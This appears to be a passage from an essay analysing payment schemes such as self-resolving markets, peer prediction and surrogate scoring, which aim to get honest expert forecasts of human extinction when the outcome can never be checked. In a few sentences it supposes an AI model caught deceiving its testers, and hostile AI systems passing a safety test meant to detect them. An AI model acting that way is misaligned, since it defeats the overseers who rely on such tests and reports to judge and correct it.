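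Because the market ends at random, no forecaster knows whether she is among the last k, so everyone has some chance of being scored. An organiser who wants to score about T forecasters sets α to 1/(T + k), so that T + k people take part on average.

Paying forecasters only for improving on their predecessors makes the uninformative equilibrium less tempting but doesn't remove it. If everyone repeated one number, those after the first would earn zero, which is less than honest forecasters expect to earn.

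The organiser could pay people sooner by comparing each forecaster with the one who reports a fixed number of places later. Srinivasan and colleagues show that if that number is even, forecasters could alternate between reporting 0% and 100% and each earn an unlimited sum. Comparing everyone with the same last forecaster prevents this and caps the organiser's losses.

### Why an honest expert expects agreement

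If the last forecaster will know everything an expert knows and more, the expert's best guess of the last forecast is her own probability. She may be sure the last forecaster will disagree with her, but she can't expect the last forecast to be higher or lower than hers on average, because that would already give her a reason to change her own.

In the example with a 5% prior and signals that are right 80% of the time, the alarmed expert reports 17.4%, and the next forecaster combines this with a signal of her own. The first expert is alarmed in 230 of the 1,000 imagined worlds. In 70 of those, the next forecaster is also alarmed and raises the estimate to 45.7%. In the other 160, she is reassured and lowers it back to 5%. Her forecasts average 17.4% over the 230 worlds.

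If a later forecaster knows everything the expert knows, the expert should expect that forecaster's estimate to equal their own on average. This is called the martingale property, and it removes the expert's incentive to move their report towards the prior. But it depends on the later forecaster reading the expert's report and believing it, and an expert who is believed can also mislead the forecaster.

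### The temptation to mislead

Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the market stands at 50%. One forecaster's evidence will put the probability at either 49% or 99%, and the next forecaster has hardly any evidence of her own. If the first forecaster believes 49% and says so, the two agree on roughly that figure, and the first forecaster's cross-entropy score is −0.69. If she believes 49% but claims 99%, the next forecaster believes her, and the first forecaster's score is about −0.06. The logarithmic score is higher when the two agree on a confident forecast than when they agree on an uncertain one.

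When the organiser pays for improvement, as in the market, a forecaster gains when she moves the forecast a long way and others follow her. In the 5% example, a reassured expert believes the probability is 1.3%. If the next forecaster's estimate is used as the reference answer, the expert expects to earn $20 by reporting honestly and $47 by raising a false alarm.

More independent evidence weakens this temptation. Suppose two further signals arrive before the organiser takes the reference answer, and the expert expects both to be reassuring. She then expects the later forecasters to undo most of the effect of her false alarm, so raising it would earn her roughly nothing, while honesty would still earn her $20.

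### Five assumptions and a number

The general proof rests on five assumptions. Forecasters care only about their average payment and update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem, and they all know this about each other. They have a common prior and know that they do. Different signals lead to different probabilities, so a reader can infer a forecaster's signal from the forecast. The signals are conditionally independent given the outcome. Every forecaster's signal carries at least a minimum amount of information about the outcome, and no signal is overwhelming.

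Two numbers express the last assumption. The first, η, is the smallest probability that any signal has under either outcome. The second, δ, measures how well a signal separates the two outcomes. It equals 1 minus a sum over all possible signals, where each term is the square root of the product of the signal's probability if humanity dies out and its probability if humanity survives. δ is 0 for a worthless signal and rises as the signal improves.

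Let the distortion be the gap between an expert's own belief and the last forecast she expects after a false report. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that it can't exceed ε if the last forecaster has at least k signals that the expert hasn't seen, where

k ≥ ln[ (1/4ε) · ((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)) ] / −ln(1 − δ)

For signals that are right 80% of the time, η and δ are both 0.2. With a tolerated distortion of 0.01, the formula gives ln(93.75)/0.223, or 20.3, so k is 21. For signals that are right 55% of the time, η is 0.45 and δ is only 0.005, so the formula gives ln(10.1)/0.00503, or 460.2, and k is 461.

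| How often signals are right | k for a distortion of 1 percentage point | k for a distortion of 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21 | 31 |
| 70% | 45 | 71 |
| 60% | 149 | 262 |
| 55% | 461 | 919 |

The last column matters for extinction because a distortion of one percentage point is more than twice the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%. The formula is conservative, and in the 5% example two signals were enough to make the false alarm unprofitable. Still, an organiser who wanted to score about 50 forecasters with weak evidence and followed the formula with a tolerance of one point would have to recruit about 511.

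Srinivasan and colleagues also give a formula for the k at which honesty becomes strictly best. For signals that are right 80% of the time, the formula gives 6, whatever the market's current estimate. Six is too few when the probability is very small. If the market stands at 0.01% and six more signals will follow, a reassured forecaster still expects to earn almost four times as much from a false alarm as from an honest report. It takes nine signals to remove the incentive to lie. When discussing their other bounds, Srinivasan and colleagues note that the curves can turn steeply near 0 and 1, but they see little practical need for forecasts there. Policy-makers who worry about extinction would need such forecasts, because they care whether the risk is 0.4% or 0.01%.

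### A panel that would know the answer

Srinivasan and colleagues describe the last forecaster as a "reasonable proxy for the ground truth". This is a modest claim for many questions, such as whether a government programme reduced unemployment, where the last forecaster might have seen most of the relevant data. The claim is much harder to justify for extinction. This follows from the paper's own equations, although no published source draws the conclusion.

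In the proof, the distortion is the product of two factors. The first depends on how far the false report is from the truth and doesn't shrink as more forecasters join. The second measures how much probability the last forecaster will, on average, still give to the outcome that doesn't happen. The distortion therefore shrinks only as fast as the last forecaster learns whether humanity will die out.

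When each signal is right 80% of the time, the formula requires 21 signals. A forecaster who starts from 5% and sees all 21 will, on average, give extinction a probability of at least 98% if it is going to happen, and at most about 0.1% if it isn't. With 461 signals that are each right 55% of the time, these averages are at least 78% and at most 1.1%. As the panel grows, its forecast approaches 0% or 100%, whichever is correct.

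Nobody thinks a few hundred specialists could pool what they know and determine today whether humanity will survive to 2100. If a very large panel shared evidence until no one had more to add and still put the chance of extinction at 3%, that would be strong evidence against the assumptions that imply pooling would reveal the answer.

One reason they fail is that experts share their sources. Suppose that ten experts have all read the same alarming paper, which is right 80% of the time, and have no other evidence. Together they know no more than one of them does, so the correct forecast from a 5% prior is 17.4%. A forecaster who treated their ten reports as independent signals would arrive at 99.998%. Forecasters could avoid this mistake if everyone knew exactly who had read what, but a list of probabilities doesn't show how much the reasons behind them overlap. A paper that everyone has read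 also adds nothing to k, which counts only evidence that the expert being scored hasn't seen.

The other reason, which would remain even if experts shared nothing, is that the evidence available now can show how dangerous the situation is but not whether humanity will survive this century. That depends partly on laws nobody has drafted, machines nobody has built and accidents that may or may not happen.

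### Moving the target

A defender of the scheme could reply that the panel needs to learn only how large the risk is given today's evidence, not the outcome itself.

To see how far this helps, suppose the world has a one-in-five chance of being dangerous, in which case the chance of extinction is 21%. Otherwise it is safe, and the chance is 1%. The overall risk is again 5%. Each expert gets a signal that is right 80% of the time about whether the world is dangerous or safe, and the signals are independent given which it is. A large panel will now settle at 21% or 1%, which is much more believable than 0 or 100%.

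The martingale property still holds after this change, because it requires only that the last forecaster shares the expert's prior and has all her evidence. The signals don't need to be independent given the outcome.

The protection against misleading reports also holds, because the original theorem applies to the question of whether the world is dangerous. The probability of extinction is 1% plus 20 percentage points times the probability that the world is dangerous, so distorting the probability of danger by one point shifts the probability of extinction by only a fifth of a point. Honesty remains an equilibrium if k is large enough. With more than two kinds of world, someone would have to extend the proof, but the same reasoning should work as long as the signals distinguish each kind from all the others.

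An organiser who pays an honest expert to predict a large panel's estimate still obtains her own probability of extinction. For example, after an alarming signal, she thinks the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. She expects the panel to end at 21% if the world is dangerous and 1% if it is safe. The average is 11%, which is also her own probability of extinction.

This revision rescues a good deal, but it removes the panel's link to the outcome. Under the original assumptions, a large panel would be right as well as honest. Under the revised ones, its forecast is only as accurate as the figures of 21% and 1%. The experts are assumed to agree on those figures from the start, as part of the common prior, and none of their signals test them.

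Suppose one expert accepts the evidence but thinks a dangerous world would bring extinction with a probability of 51%, and knows that everyone else uses 21%. After an alarming signal, she believes the risk is 26%. But she expects the final forecast to average 11%, because the others use the lower figure, so she does best to report 11%. The market forecast then reflects her evidence but not her disagreement.

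The revised market therefore obtains each expert's private evidence, converted into a probability by a rule the whole panel shares. This would be valuable if experts disagreed mainly because some had seen test results that others hadn't. It helps little if they draw different conclusions from the same arguments, which is a large part of the dispute over AI.

In *Carroll Mechanisms*, a research agenda for collective reasoning with markets, Brown and McCormick (2026) conclude that self-resolving markets need a common prior to elicit truthful reports. If signals revealed the outcome, differences between priors would eventually stop mattering, because enough evidence would bring everyone to the same forecast. Those differences persist when the evidence leaves the outcome open. An AI expert might put the probability of extinction at 3% and think that the last forecaster is equally likely to be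 a colleague who will say 3% or a superforecaster who will say 0.4%, whatever anyone reports before then. Her best report is 1.7%, which neither group believes.

The organiser could instead define the target as what an ideally informed and perfectly rational panel would say. An expert who trusted such a panel would expect its forecast, on average, to match her own probability. But nobody can convene that panel, so its forecast is unobservable too. The organiser has to base payment on the forecast of real people, and an expert who thinks they will fall short of the ideal will adjust her answer to match the mistakes she expects them to make.

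Srinivasan and colleagues suggest a variant in which the organiser places k trusted forecasters at the end of the market, which removes the worry about who happens to come last. Everyone else's incentives then depend on how the trusted group will weigh the evidence. An organiser who trusts the group's judgement could also show it the other experts' arguments and ask for its estimate directly.

### Doubts about the market and later designs

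Lehmann doubts that such markets will work. He calls them a bubble without fundamental value and considers the name misleading, since the scheme is closer to sequential peer prediction than to an ordinary market. The theorem partly answers his objection. If later signals revealed the outcome, a forecast would have a fundamental value, because later forecasters would correct any price that strayed from it. His objection is much stronger for extinction, where the forecast ultimately rests on what later forecasters will say.

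In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024), Bayesian Investor recalls criticising an older proposal, from the book *Predictocracy*, to settle contracts without reference to the truth. In a simple market of that kind, the organiser would pay everyone at the market price at some moment. A trader with enough money could push the price up and collect, and others would have no dependable reward for pushing it back down. Random stopping and the gap of k forecasters make this manipulation harder, but they protect the market only if the later forecasters bring independent evidence and use it.

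Lehmann mentions a 2019 market on whether psychology studies would replicate. The replications took much longer than planned, so the researchers paid out at the final prices, and no participant objected. Lehmann points out that the case doesn't show how such payouts affect incentives, because the traders had believed they were betting on real outcomes. There is little evidence from traders who knew their pay would not depend on the real outcome. In one laboratory experiment, reported in *Self-resolving information markets*, such traders behaved much as people do in ordinary markets. Srinivasan and colleagues call empirical tests the most important next step.

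Later work has concentrated on getting forecasters to reveal their reasons. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 follow-up by Srinivasan and others that asks participants for rationales instead of probabilities. Its premise is that forecasters draw on overlapping sources, so their probabilities alone don't show which information is shared and which is new. Asking for rationales addresses the problem of the ten experts who had all read the same paper.

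Hossain and colleagues, who include Yiling Chen from the 2023 paper, go further by letting traders submit evidence alongside their forecasts. When there is no outcome to wait for, the organiser uses this evidence to settle the question. The market closes once traders have submitted a set number of items. The organiser then draws the winning answer at random, with answers supported by a larger share of the items more likely to win. Hossain and colleagues prove that a trader can gain only a small amount by withholding evidence or misreporting her belief.

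The belief here is about how the market will resolve, which Hossain and colleagues distinguish from a belief about the underlying event. Their running example is the question of which of two AI language models is better at a task. The result on each test question is a piece of evidence, and the results on a large enough set come close to being the answer.

Evidence about extinction doesn't add up in this way. Suppose that 30% of the submitted items favour extinction and 70% favour survival. The draw has a temperature parameter, which sets how strongly the draw favours the better-supported answer. The market would resolve to extinction with a probability of 1.8% at a temperature of 0.1, and 11.9% at 0.2. An honest trader's report would therefore depend on the temperature the organiser chose. The collected evidence might be useful to a reader, but the price wouldn't be an estimate of the risk.

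*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) also proposes a market for scientific questions on which nobody knows how the experts' information is related. The market divides gains and losses according to the information collected. The paper starts from the one case in which a market is almost guaranteed to succeed, where all the experts assign the same probability and believe that the others do too. It notes that no combination of experts' beliefs can contain more information than the beliefs themselves.

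### Correcting a poor reference answer

The organiser could use an unreliable reference answer and correct for its errors, instead of looking for a forecaster who knows nearly everything. Liu, Wang and Chen (2020) show in *Surrogate Scoring Rules* how to do this when the organiser knows how often the reference is wrong.

Let z be a reference answer of 1 (yes) or 0 (no). Let e₁ be the chance that it says no when the truth is yes, and e₀ the chance that it says yes when the truth is no. Let S₁ and S₀ be what a proper scoring rule such as the Brier reward would pay for the expert's report if the event happened and if it didn't. The organiser pays

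if z = 1: [(1 − e₀) · S₁ − e₁ · S₀] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

if z = 0: [(1 − e₁) · S₀ − e₀ · S₁] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

The errors then cancel on average, so the expert's expected payment is exactly S₁ if the event is going to happen and exactly S₀ if it isn't. She has the same incentives as if the organiser already knew the outcome, provided that the reference's errors are independent of her signal given that outcome. The scheme doesn't pull her report towards the prior, and the reference forecaster needn't know more than she does.

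To obtain z, Liu and colleagues pick another forecaster at random and draw yes with the probability she reported, and no otherwise. If she said 17.4%, the draw comes up yes 17.4% of the time.

This makes the payments very erratic for unlikely events. In the 5% example, a draw from an honest peer's forecast comes up "no" 85.8% of the time even when humanity is going to die out, and "yes" 4.5% of the time when it isn't. The draw is so uninformative that the correction has to magnify its effect about tenfold. On a $1,000 Brier reward, an expert who reports 17.4% receives $1,275 if the draw is "no" and owes about $5,480 if it is "yes". These amounts give her the right incentive on average, but a cautious expert would refuse the contract.

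The organiser also needs to know the error rates. Liu and colleagues estimate them from the answers to many similar questions, without learning the true answer to any question. The organiser counts how often one forecaster's draw is yes, how often two forecasters' draws are both yes, and how often three forecasters' draws are all yes. From these frequencies he can solve for the two error rates and the share of questions whose true answer is yes, if he knows whether that share is above or below one half.

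With enough questions and forecasters, honesty pays best whatever strategy the other forecasters use, as long as their reports carry some information about the truth. This is a stronger guarantee than a truthful equilibrium.

Extinction, however, is a single question, and there aren't a thousand others like it. Even if there were, the draws for three forecasters would all be yes only about once in every 4,300 questions like the 5% example. The organiser could learn more from each question by using more than three forecasters, but he would still need many questions, including some whose true answer was yes. If he took the error rates from forecasts of elections or wars, he would be assuming that experts on extinction make mistakes about as often as people who forecast those events.

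Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 existing sets of forecasts and judgements, on subjects ranging from geopolitics to state capitals and the prices of artworks. They compared each person's surrogate score with their score against the real answers. For the Brier and logarithmic rules, the correlation exceeded 0.8 in nine of the 14 sets. With proxy scoring, it did so in at most six. Surrogate scores can therefore identify accurate forecasters on ordinary questions. The test couldn't show whether paying people by these scores makes them more honest, because nobody had been paid that way.

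Like the self-resolving market, the method depends on independent evidence. Liu and colleagues assume that forecasters share no side information they could use to coordinate their reports, and state that if they did, no mechanism could elicit honest predictions without access to the truth. Experts on extinction share a great deal of such information.

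## What does a guarantee of truthfulness promise about extinction estimates?

Payment schemes for unverifiable questions usually come with a theorem that telling the truth is an equilibrium. Srinivasan and colleagues, for example, prove that in their self-resolving market it is an equilibrium for every forecaster to report honestly and to believe that earlier forecasters did the same. The theorem shows only that honesty pays an expert best when all the others are honest, everyone started from the same prior, and nobody cares about anything except the money. It does not guarantee that the scheme will make a panel on extinction honest. The calculations below that apply such theorems to extinction have no published source.

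### Honesty that depends on other people's honesty

Scoring forecasts against the real outcome makes honesty a dominant strategy, meaning it pays best whatever the other forecasters do. A truthful equilibrium is a weaker guarantee, because honesty is sure to pay best only if the others are honest too.

No scheme can offer the stronger guarantee without access to the truth. Suppose an expert believes that all her colleagues will answer "reassuring" whatever evidence they have seen. Under any payment formula, her expected payment for each answer then doesn't depend on her own evidence. If "reassuring" pays best after reassuring evidence, it also pays best after alarming evidence. The organiser can avoid rewarding a lie in one of these cases only by paying the same for both answers, which gives the expert no reason to prefer the honest one.

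An expert can lose the incentive to be honest if she expects even a few of her peers to be dishonest. In the earlier example of Miller and colleagues' scheme, with a 5% prior, the organiser predicts a 30.4% chance of an alarmed peer if an expert answers "alarming" and 20.8% if she answers "reassuring". Suppose an alarmed expert thinks one peer in five will play safe by answering "reassuring" whatever they believe. She then puts the chance of her peer answering "alarming" at 24.3%, which is closer to 20.8% than to 30.4%, so she does best to answer "reassuring" too. She loses the incentive to be honest once she expects more than about 16% of her peers to play safe.

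Some later schemes are called "dominantly truthful", which Lehmann warns readers not to confuse with a dominant strategy. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) defines the term to mean that honest reporting earns at least as much as any alternative, whatever the other experts do. Honesty must earn strictly more than an uninformative answer only if the others are honest; otherwise the two may earn the same. Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, adds that the guarantee in its basic form compares honesty only with strategies that apply one fixed rule to each question separately. It doesn't cover an expert who plans her answers to all the questions together.

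### When everyone gives the same answer

A scheme may also have other equilibria besides the truthful one. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) explain in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* why uninformative equilibria are inevitable. If nobody else's answer depends on private information, an expert gains nothing by basing hers on it. In their words, a scheme can reward people only "for coordination, not for accuracy".

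Experts may even earn more in the uninformative equilibrium than by reporting honestly. In the 5% example, honest experts earn an average of $825 of a $1,000 Brier reward under the scheme of Miller and colleagues. Each earns $957 if they all say "reassuring" without looking at any evidence, and $516 if they all say "alarming". In either case, no expert can earn more by changing her answer alone. On a panel asked for numbers, the equivalent is for everyone to write 1%.

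Later designers tried to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed giving two people several similar questions. The organiser pays them for agreeing on the same question, then deducts an amount based on how often their answers to different questions agree. With many questions like the 5% example, two honest experts would agree 68% of the time on the same question and 64.6% of the time across different questions. At $100 a match, each would earn an average of $3.42 per question. Two experts who always said "reassuring" would earn nothing, because they would agree just as often across different questions as on the same one.

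This works for questions with two answers if the experts' signals are positively correlated, as *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) points out. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal, Frongillo and Parkes, 2016) extends the idea to questions with more answers. Its Correlated Agreement scheme pays for pairs of answers that tend to occur together, even if the answers differ. No equilibrium pays more than honesty, and honesty pays strictly more than answering without looking at the evidence. The organiser must know in advance which answers tend to occur together or learn this from many questions, in which case the guarantee is approximate.

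Kong and Grant Schoenebeck generalised the approach in 2019 by basing each expert's pay on the mutual information between her answers and her peer's, which measures how much one set of answers helps to predict the other. Answering carelessly or at random can only reduce the mutual information. But an organiser can't get an unbiased estimate of the usual measure of mutual information from any fixed number of answers.

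### How many questions, and how similar

In *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019), Kong replaced the usual measure with one that needs only twice as many questions as there are possible answers. Kong later proved that two experts need at least that many if the scheme pays nothing on average for unrelated answers and never rewards an expert for scrambling her own. A choice between "alarming" and "reassuring" therefore needs four questions, and estimates in whole percentages from 0 to 100 need 202. If one expert answers in percentages and her peer answers only "alarming" or "reassuring", no such scheme can pay the first expert anything on average.

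For two possible answers, one of Kong's payment rules is short enough to write out. Let x₁ to x₄ be an expert's answers to the four questions and y₁ to y₄ her peer's, and let I( ) equal 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. Each of them receives

I(x₁ = x₂ and y₁ = y₂) − 2 · I(x₁ = x₂ and y₁ = y₃) + I(x₁ = x₂ and y₃ = y₄)

If everyone always gives the same answer, this comes to 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. With four questions like the 5% example and $1,000 per unit, honest experts earn $1.17 on average, but they can gain or lose $2,000 on a single set of answers.

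The proof requires the experts' signals on each of the four questions to be independent draws from the same distribution, as they might be when a website asks people to rate four films. Questions about the risks from AI, pandemics, asteroids and nuclear war don't meet this requirement, because experts rely on different kinds of evidence for each, some far more reliable than others.

Four deadlines for the same event don't fit it either. An expert whose evidence alarms her about extinction by 2070 will probably also be alarmed about 2080, 2090 and 2100. If each expert gives the same honest answer to all four questions, the rule again pays 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, so honest experts earn the same as careless ones.

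Even if the organiser had enough questions, matching exact numbers would be a poor way to pay for probabilities. *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) proposes a scheme that pays more for matching on rare answers than on popular ones. Lehmann points out that under this rule two experts who say 8% and 9% earn nothing, although they nearly agree.

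A few schemes need only one question to make the uninformative equilibrium unattractive. In the self-resolving market, forecasters who just repeat the current number earn nothing. In source differential peer prediction, which Lehmann describes, one person predicts a second person's answer, then revises the prediction after seeing a third person's answer. The third person earns more if the revised prediction is accurate, so a useful answer pays better than a useless one. These schemes suit extinction estimates better than those that need many questions, but they still rely on experts expecting their colleagues to be honest.

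### Swapped labels and easy signals

A panel could also swap the labels, so that alarmed experts say "reassuring" and reassured ones say "alarming". Two experts who did this under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme would still earn $3.42 per question, because their answers would match as often as before. Lehmann notes that even schemes designed to prevent collusion can't distinguish honest answers from a collective reversal. Kong proves that any payment meeting the usual conditions stays the same when an expert relabels her answers.

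A panel is unlikely to reverse its answers by accident, and Srinivasan and colleagues consider such equilibria less plausible than honesty. A shared habit of understatement seems more likely. If high estimates of extinction risk were embarrassing, everyone who believed 10% might report 1%, and everyone who believed 1% might report 0.1%. This too is a relabelling, so a scheme that pays only for the statistical relationship between answers would pay the same as for honest answers. A scheme that pays for closeness would pay more, because the reduced numbers are closer together.

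Experts can also coordinate on real information that the organiser doesn't want. Students marking the same essay, for example, can all notice its length or grammar without following the argument. Gao and colleagues prove that for every scheme that uses only reports and requires no prior knowledge of how signals are distributed, there is a situation in which honest, careful answers pay less than answers based on an easy signal. They reason that if a scheme can elicit two kinds of signal, one of them pays at least as well as the other. When that one takes no effort to observe and the other does, everyone is better off reporting the easy one.

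Experts might use an easy signal of existential risk, such as how often a hazard has been in the news. Suppose they answer questions about many hazards, half of which have had a lot of coverage. They call the heavily covered hazards alarming and the rest reassuring, so their answers always match on the same hazard and match half the time on different hazards. At $100 a match, they earn $50 per question, compared with $3.42 for studying the evidence in the 5% example.

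Gao and colleagues prefer to check some answers against those of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant who marks a few essays, and pay a flat fee for the rest. This makes honesty a dominant strategy again, and they show that it needs no more checking than the combinations of checking and peer prediction they examined. The method can't be used for extinction forecasts, because nobody can check even one of them.

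Kong and Schoenebeck propose a remedy that requires no checking. They assume that people with more expertise know what those with less believe. The organiser asks experts for the superficial answer as well as their own and pays more for the deeper information. This assumption doesn't identify who has more expertise on extinction, because AI specialists can roughly predict what superforecasters will say and superforecasters can read the specialists' estimates.

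### Two camps with the same evidence

The common prior is a demanding assumption because it rules out most lasting disagreement. As Srinivasan and colleagues recount, Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people with a common prior can't hold different probabilities for an event once those probabilities are common knowledge. Many people who study extinction know each other's estimates well and still disagree. Unless they badly misjudge what the others believe, they either don't share a prior or don't update their beliefs as the theorems require.

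Suppose a panel is split into two equal camps that have read the same papers and have no private evidence. The pessimists put the risk at 10% and the optimists at 0.5%, and everyone knows this. The organiser pays each expert more the closer her estimate is to a reference answer from the other camp. A pessimist who expects optimists to answer honestly does best to report 0.5%, and an optimist who expects the same of pessimists does best to report 10%. An organiser who took these reports at face value would attribute each camp's opinion to the other.

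If the reference answers come from both camps, the best reports lie in between. The table is based on the assumption that each expert expects the others to be honest.

| Chance that the reference answer comes from the other camp | Best report for a pessimist (believes 10%) | Best report for an optimist (believes 0.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 5.25% | 5.25% |
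| 100% | 0.5% | 10% |

The panel's average is 5.25% in every row, so an organiser who wanted only the average would lose nothing. But with an even mix, every expert would report 5.25%, a figure none of them believes, and the organiser could not tell how much they disagreed. If the experts also expect one another to report whatever pays most, any number the whole panel settles on is an equilibrium.

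The camps may also draw opposite conclusions from the same new evidence. If testers catch an AI model deceiving them, pessimists may be alarmed that it tried, while optimists may be reassured that the testers noticed. Suppose the camps split like this over every test result, and each finds half of the results alarming. Honest answers from a pessimist and an optimist would then never match on the same question, but would match half the time across different questions. Under the scheme of Dasgupta and Ghosh, each would lose $50 per question by being honest, and could gain $50 by giving the other camp's reading instead. Correlated Agreement could solve this by detecting that a pessimist's "alarming" goes with an optimist's "reassuring", but it would need many similar questions to do so.

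The organiser could instead compare pessimists and optimists only with others in their own camp. Each expert would then be compared with people who share roughly her prior, so both camps would have a reason to be honest. I expect this would work better than mixing them, if the organiser could tell which camp each expert belonged to. But he would still get 10% from one camp and 0.5% from the other, and the payments would give him no reason to prefer either estimate.

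Some schemes do not require a common prior. Lehmann describes bets, devised by Aurélien Baillon and Yan Xu, that reveal private signals even when experts with the same information reach different conclusions. These bets work only for questions with two answers. They also reveal signals rather than probabilities, and the two camps here have no private signals to reveal.

### Experts who care about the result

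The theorems assume that an expert cares only about the payment when she answers. But an expert who wants stricter AI regulation may want the published estimate to be high, and one who fears looking foolish may want her own estimate to be low.

A weak motive of this kind can outweigh a large reward. Let S be the stake in a Brier reward, and let b be the amount an expert would pay to raise her published estimate from 0 to 100%, with each point worth the same to her. If the organiser could score her against the outcome, her best report would be

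q = p + b / (2S)

as long as that number lies between 0 and 1. If each extra percentage point is worth $1 to her, b is $100. With a $1,000 stake, she reports five points more than she believes, so a belief of 1% becomes a report of 6%. If she would instead pay $1 for each point less, she reports zero whenever she believes 5% or less. To keep the distortion down to a tenth of a point, the organiser would need a stake of $50,000 for each expert.

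When experts are paid for closeness to a peer's forecast rather than to an outcome, a shared motive to report high numbers can distort their estimates more and more. Suppose each expert does best to report five points more than she expects from her peer. If she knows that her colleagues have the same motive, she expects them to add five points too, so she adds another five to that. This reasoning stops only at 100%, or at zero if all the experts want to look sober instead. Ordinary scoring prevents this spiral because no one can change the outcome by reporting a different number.

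These figures leave out experts' dislike of lying, which may matter more than the money. With a $1,000 stake, the expert who adds five points gains only $2.50 on balance, and many people would not misstate their opinion for that. Lehmann also describes a model of peer betting by Baillon and others. The model accounts for effort, a preference for honesty, and motives that work against honesty. In it, larger rewards make people more truthful, while the opposing motives make them work less. The model is a better basis for designing payments than assuming that experts are indifferent to lying, but peer betting handles only questions with two answers.

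### An error that everyone shares

Suppose now that the organiser has solved all these problems, and every expert on the panel works hard and reports exactly what she believes. He still can't use the payments to find out whether the panel is right. The argument is short:

1. The payments depend only on what the experts report.
2. Experts who all make the same mistake can report exactly what they would have reported if they had been right.
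3. The payments are then the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from them which case is the real one.

For example, suppose every expert trusts a test meant to detect hidden hostility in AI systems. All the current systems pass, and the experts put the risk of extinction at 0.4%. If the test works, that may be about right. If hostile systems can pass the test, the risk may be 10%. The experts see the same results, write the same reports and receive the same payments in either case. The organiser can give them a reason to be honest but can't certify that their estimates are accurate.

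The first premise is true by definition when experts are paid without using the outcome. Adding a lottery to the payments would make no difference, because its odds could depend only on the reports. The second premise is false in some theorems because they assume conditionally independent signals, which would let a large panel reveal the truth. But the payments do not make that assumption true. Srinivasan and colleagues themselves suggest that signals may be independent only once effort and expertise are fixed as well as the outcome.

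A defender of these schemes can reply that payments are useful even if they certify nothing, because anyone who combines experts' estimates needs honest and careful ones, and good incentives help to supply them. According to Lehmann, incentives lead to effort, effort to additional information, and information to accuracy.

I think this is right but limited. When payment for closeness pulls reports towards the prior, no method of averaging can recover the lost evidence. Honest answers also let an analyst do more than average them. Lehmann describes a method by Asa Palley and Jack Soll in which each forecaster also predicts what her peers will say, and the analyst uses these predictions to avoid counting shared information many times. The method clearly helped when people estimated the bias of a coin, but it reduced errors by only about 1% for college basketball games. It corrects for giving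 shared information too much weight, so it doesn't help if that information is wrong.

Better incentives improve an average estimate less when the experts share more of their error. Suppose that a typical expert's estimate is off by four percentage points, and that half of the variance of the errors is common to all experts. The average of 50 estimates is then typically off by 2.86 points. If payment halved each expert's individual error, the average would be off by 2.84 points. With only five experts, the same improvement would reduce the error from 3.1 points to 2.9. Incentives are therefore most useful on small panels, because nearly all the error in a large panel's average is shared error, which they don't reduce.

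Harder work might expose the shared error, but no formula that uses only the experts' reports, all collected at the same time, can reward an expert for a discovery she is confident the others have missed. Suppose she discovers that the test for hostility doesn't work. Her discovery doesn't change what she expects the others to report, so it doesn't change what she expects to earn from any answer. The answer that paid best before the discovery still pays best after it. Such a formula can still reward her for finding what her colleagues are also likely to find.

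A market in which experts report one after another gives her a better chance, because later experts can respond to her report. But if they see only a jump from 0.4% to 10%, they can't tell whether she found a flaw in the test, made a mistake or wants to frighten them. To change their minds, she would have to show them how a hostile system passed the test and let them repeat the experiment.

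## Do people report more honestly or accurately when paid this way?

The theorems assume that experts work out which answer pays best and expect their colleagues to do the same. Only experiments can show whether people behave this way, and there have been few. Lehmann found evidence for only a handful of the schemes he reviewed, and he considers most of that evidence weak.

An organiser who can't observe the outcome must either use such a scheme or ask people without paying them. The scheme is therefore worth its cost only if it produces better answers than a flat fee, and Lehmann observes that people mostly answer well without any incentive. Many of the experiments below make this comparison, using questions whose answers the experimenters knew or would soon learn. None of them concerned extinction, and the calculations that apply their results to extinction have no published source.

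### Learning to agree on a false answer

In the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, the method made people less honest. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) recruited more than 3,000 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each player played a child on Halloween. The children visited one of two equally likely types of house, which gave out M&M's and gummy bears in different proportions, and each child secretly received one sweet. A clown then asked each child which kind she got and paid her based on her answer and the other children's answers.

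The game has the same structure as the earlier example of alarmed and reassured experts. The type of house represents the outcome that nobody can check, and the sweet represents a private signal. Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds. Players couldn't talk to each other but could see a summary of the others' past claims. Each player earned $1 plus her average reward per round, which could range from 10 cents to $1.50.

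Under the first payment rule that Gao and colleagues describe, honest players earn an average of 91 cents a round. If all players instead claim the same kind of sweet every round, whatever they received, each earns $1.50 for one kind or $1.20 for the other. When uninformative answers like these paid more than honesty, most players learned to give them.

Gao and colleagues also tried to make those answers unattractive. In one rule for four players, unanimous claims pay 80 cents each, but a player whose claim differs from the other three gets 90 cents. In another, unanimous claims pay 15 cents each, while honest claims pay 50 cents on average. Such rules stopped players from settling on one answer but did not make them honest. Another 411 people played alone for a fixed reward, with nothing to gain by lying, and most told the truth throughout.

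You can't tell from a single claim whether a player is honest, because someone who receives M&M's and says so may be telling the truth or may say "M&M's" every time. Gao and colleagues inferred the players' strategies from whole sequences of sweets and claims. They used a hidden Markov model, which treats a player's strategy as an unobserved state that can change from round to round.

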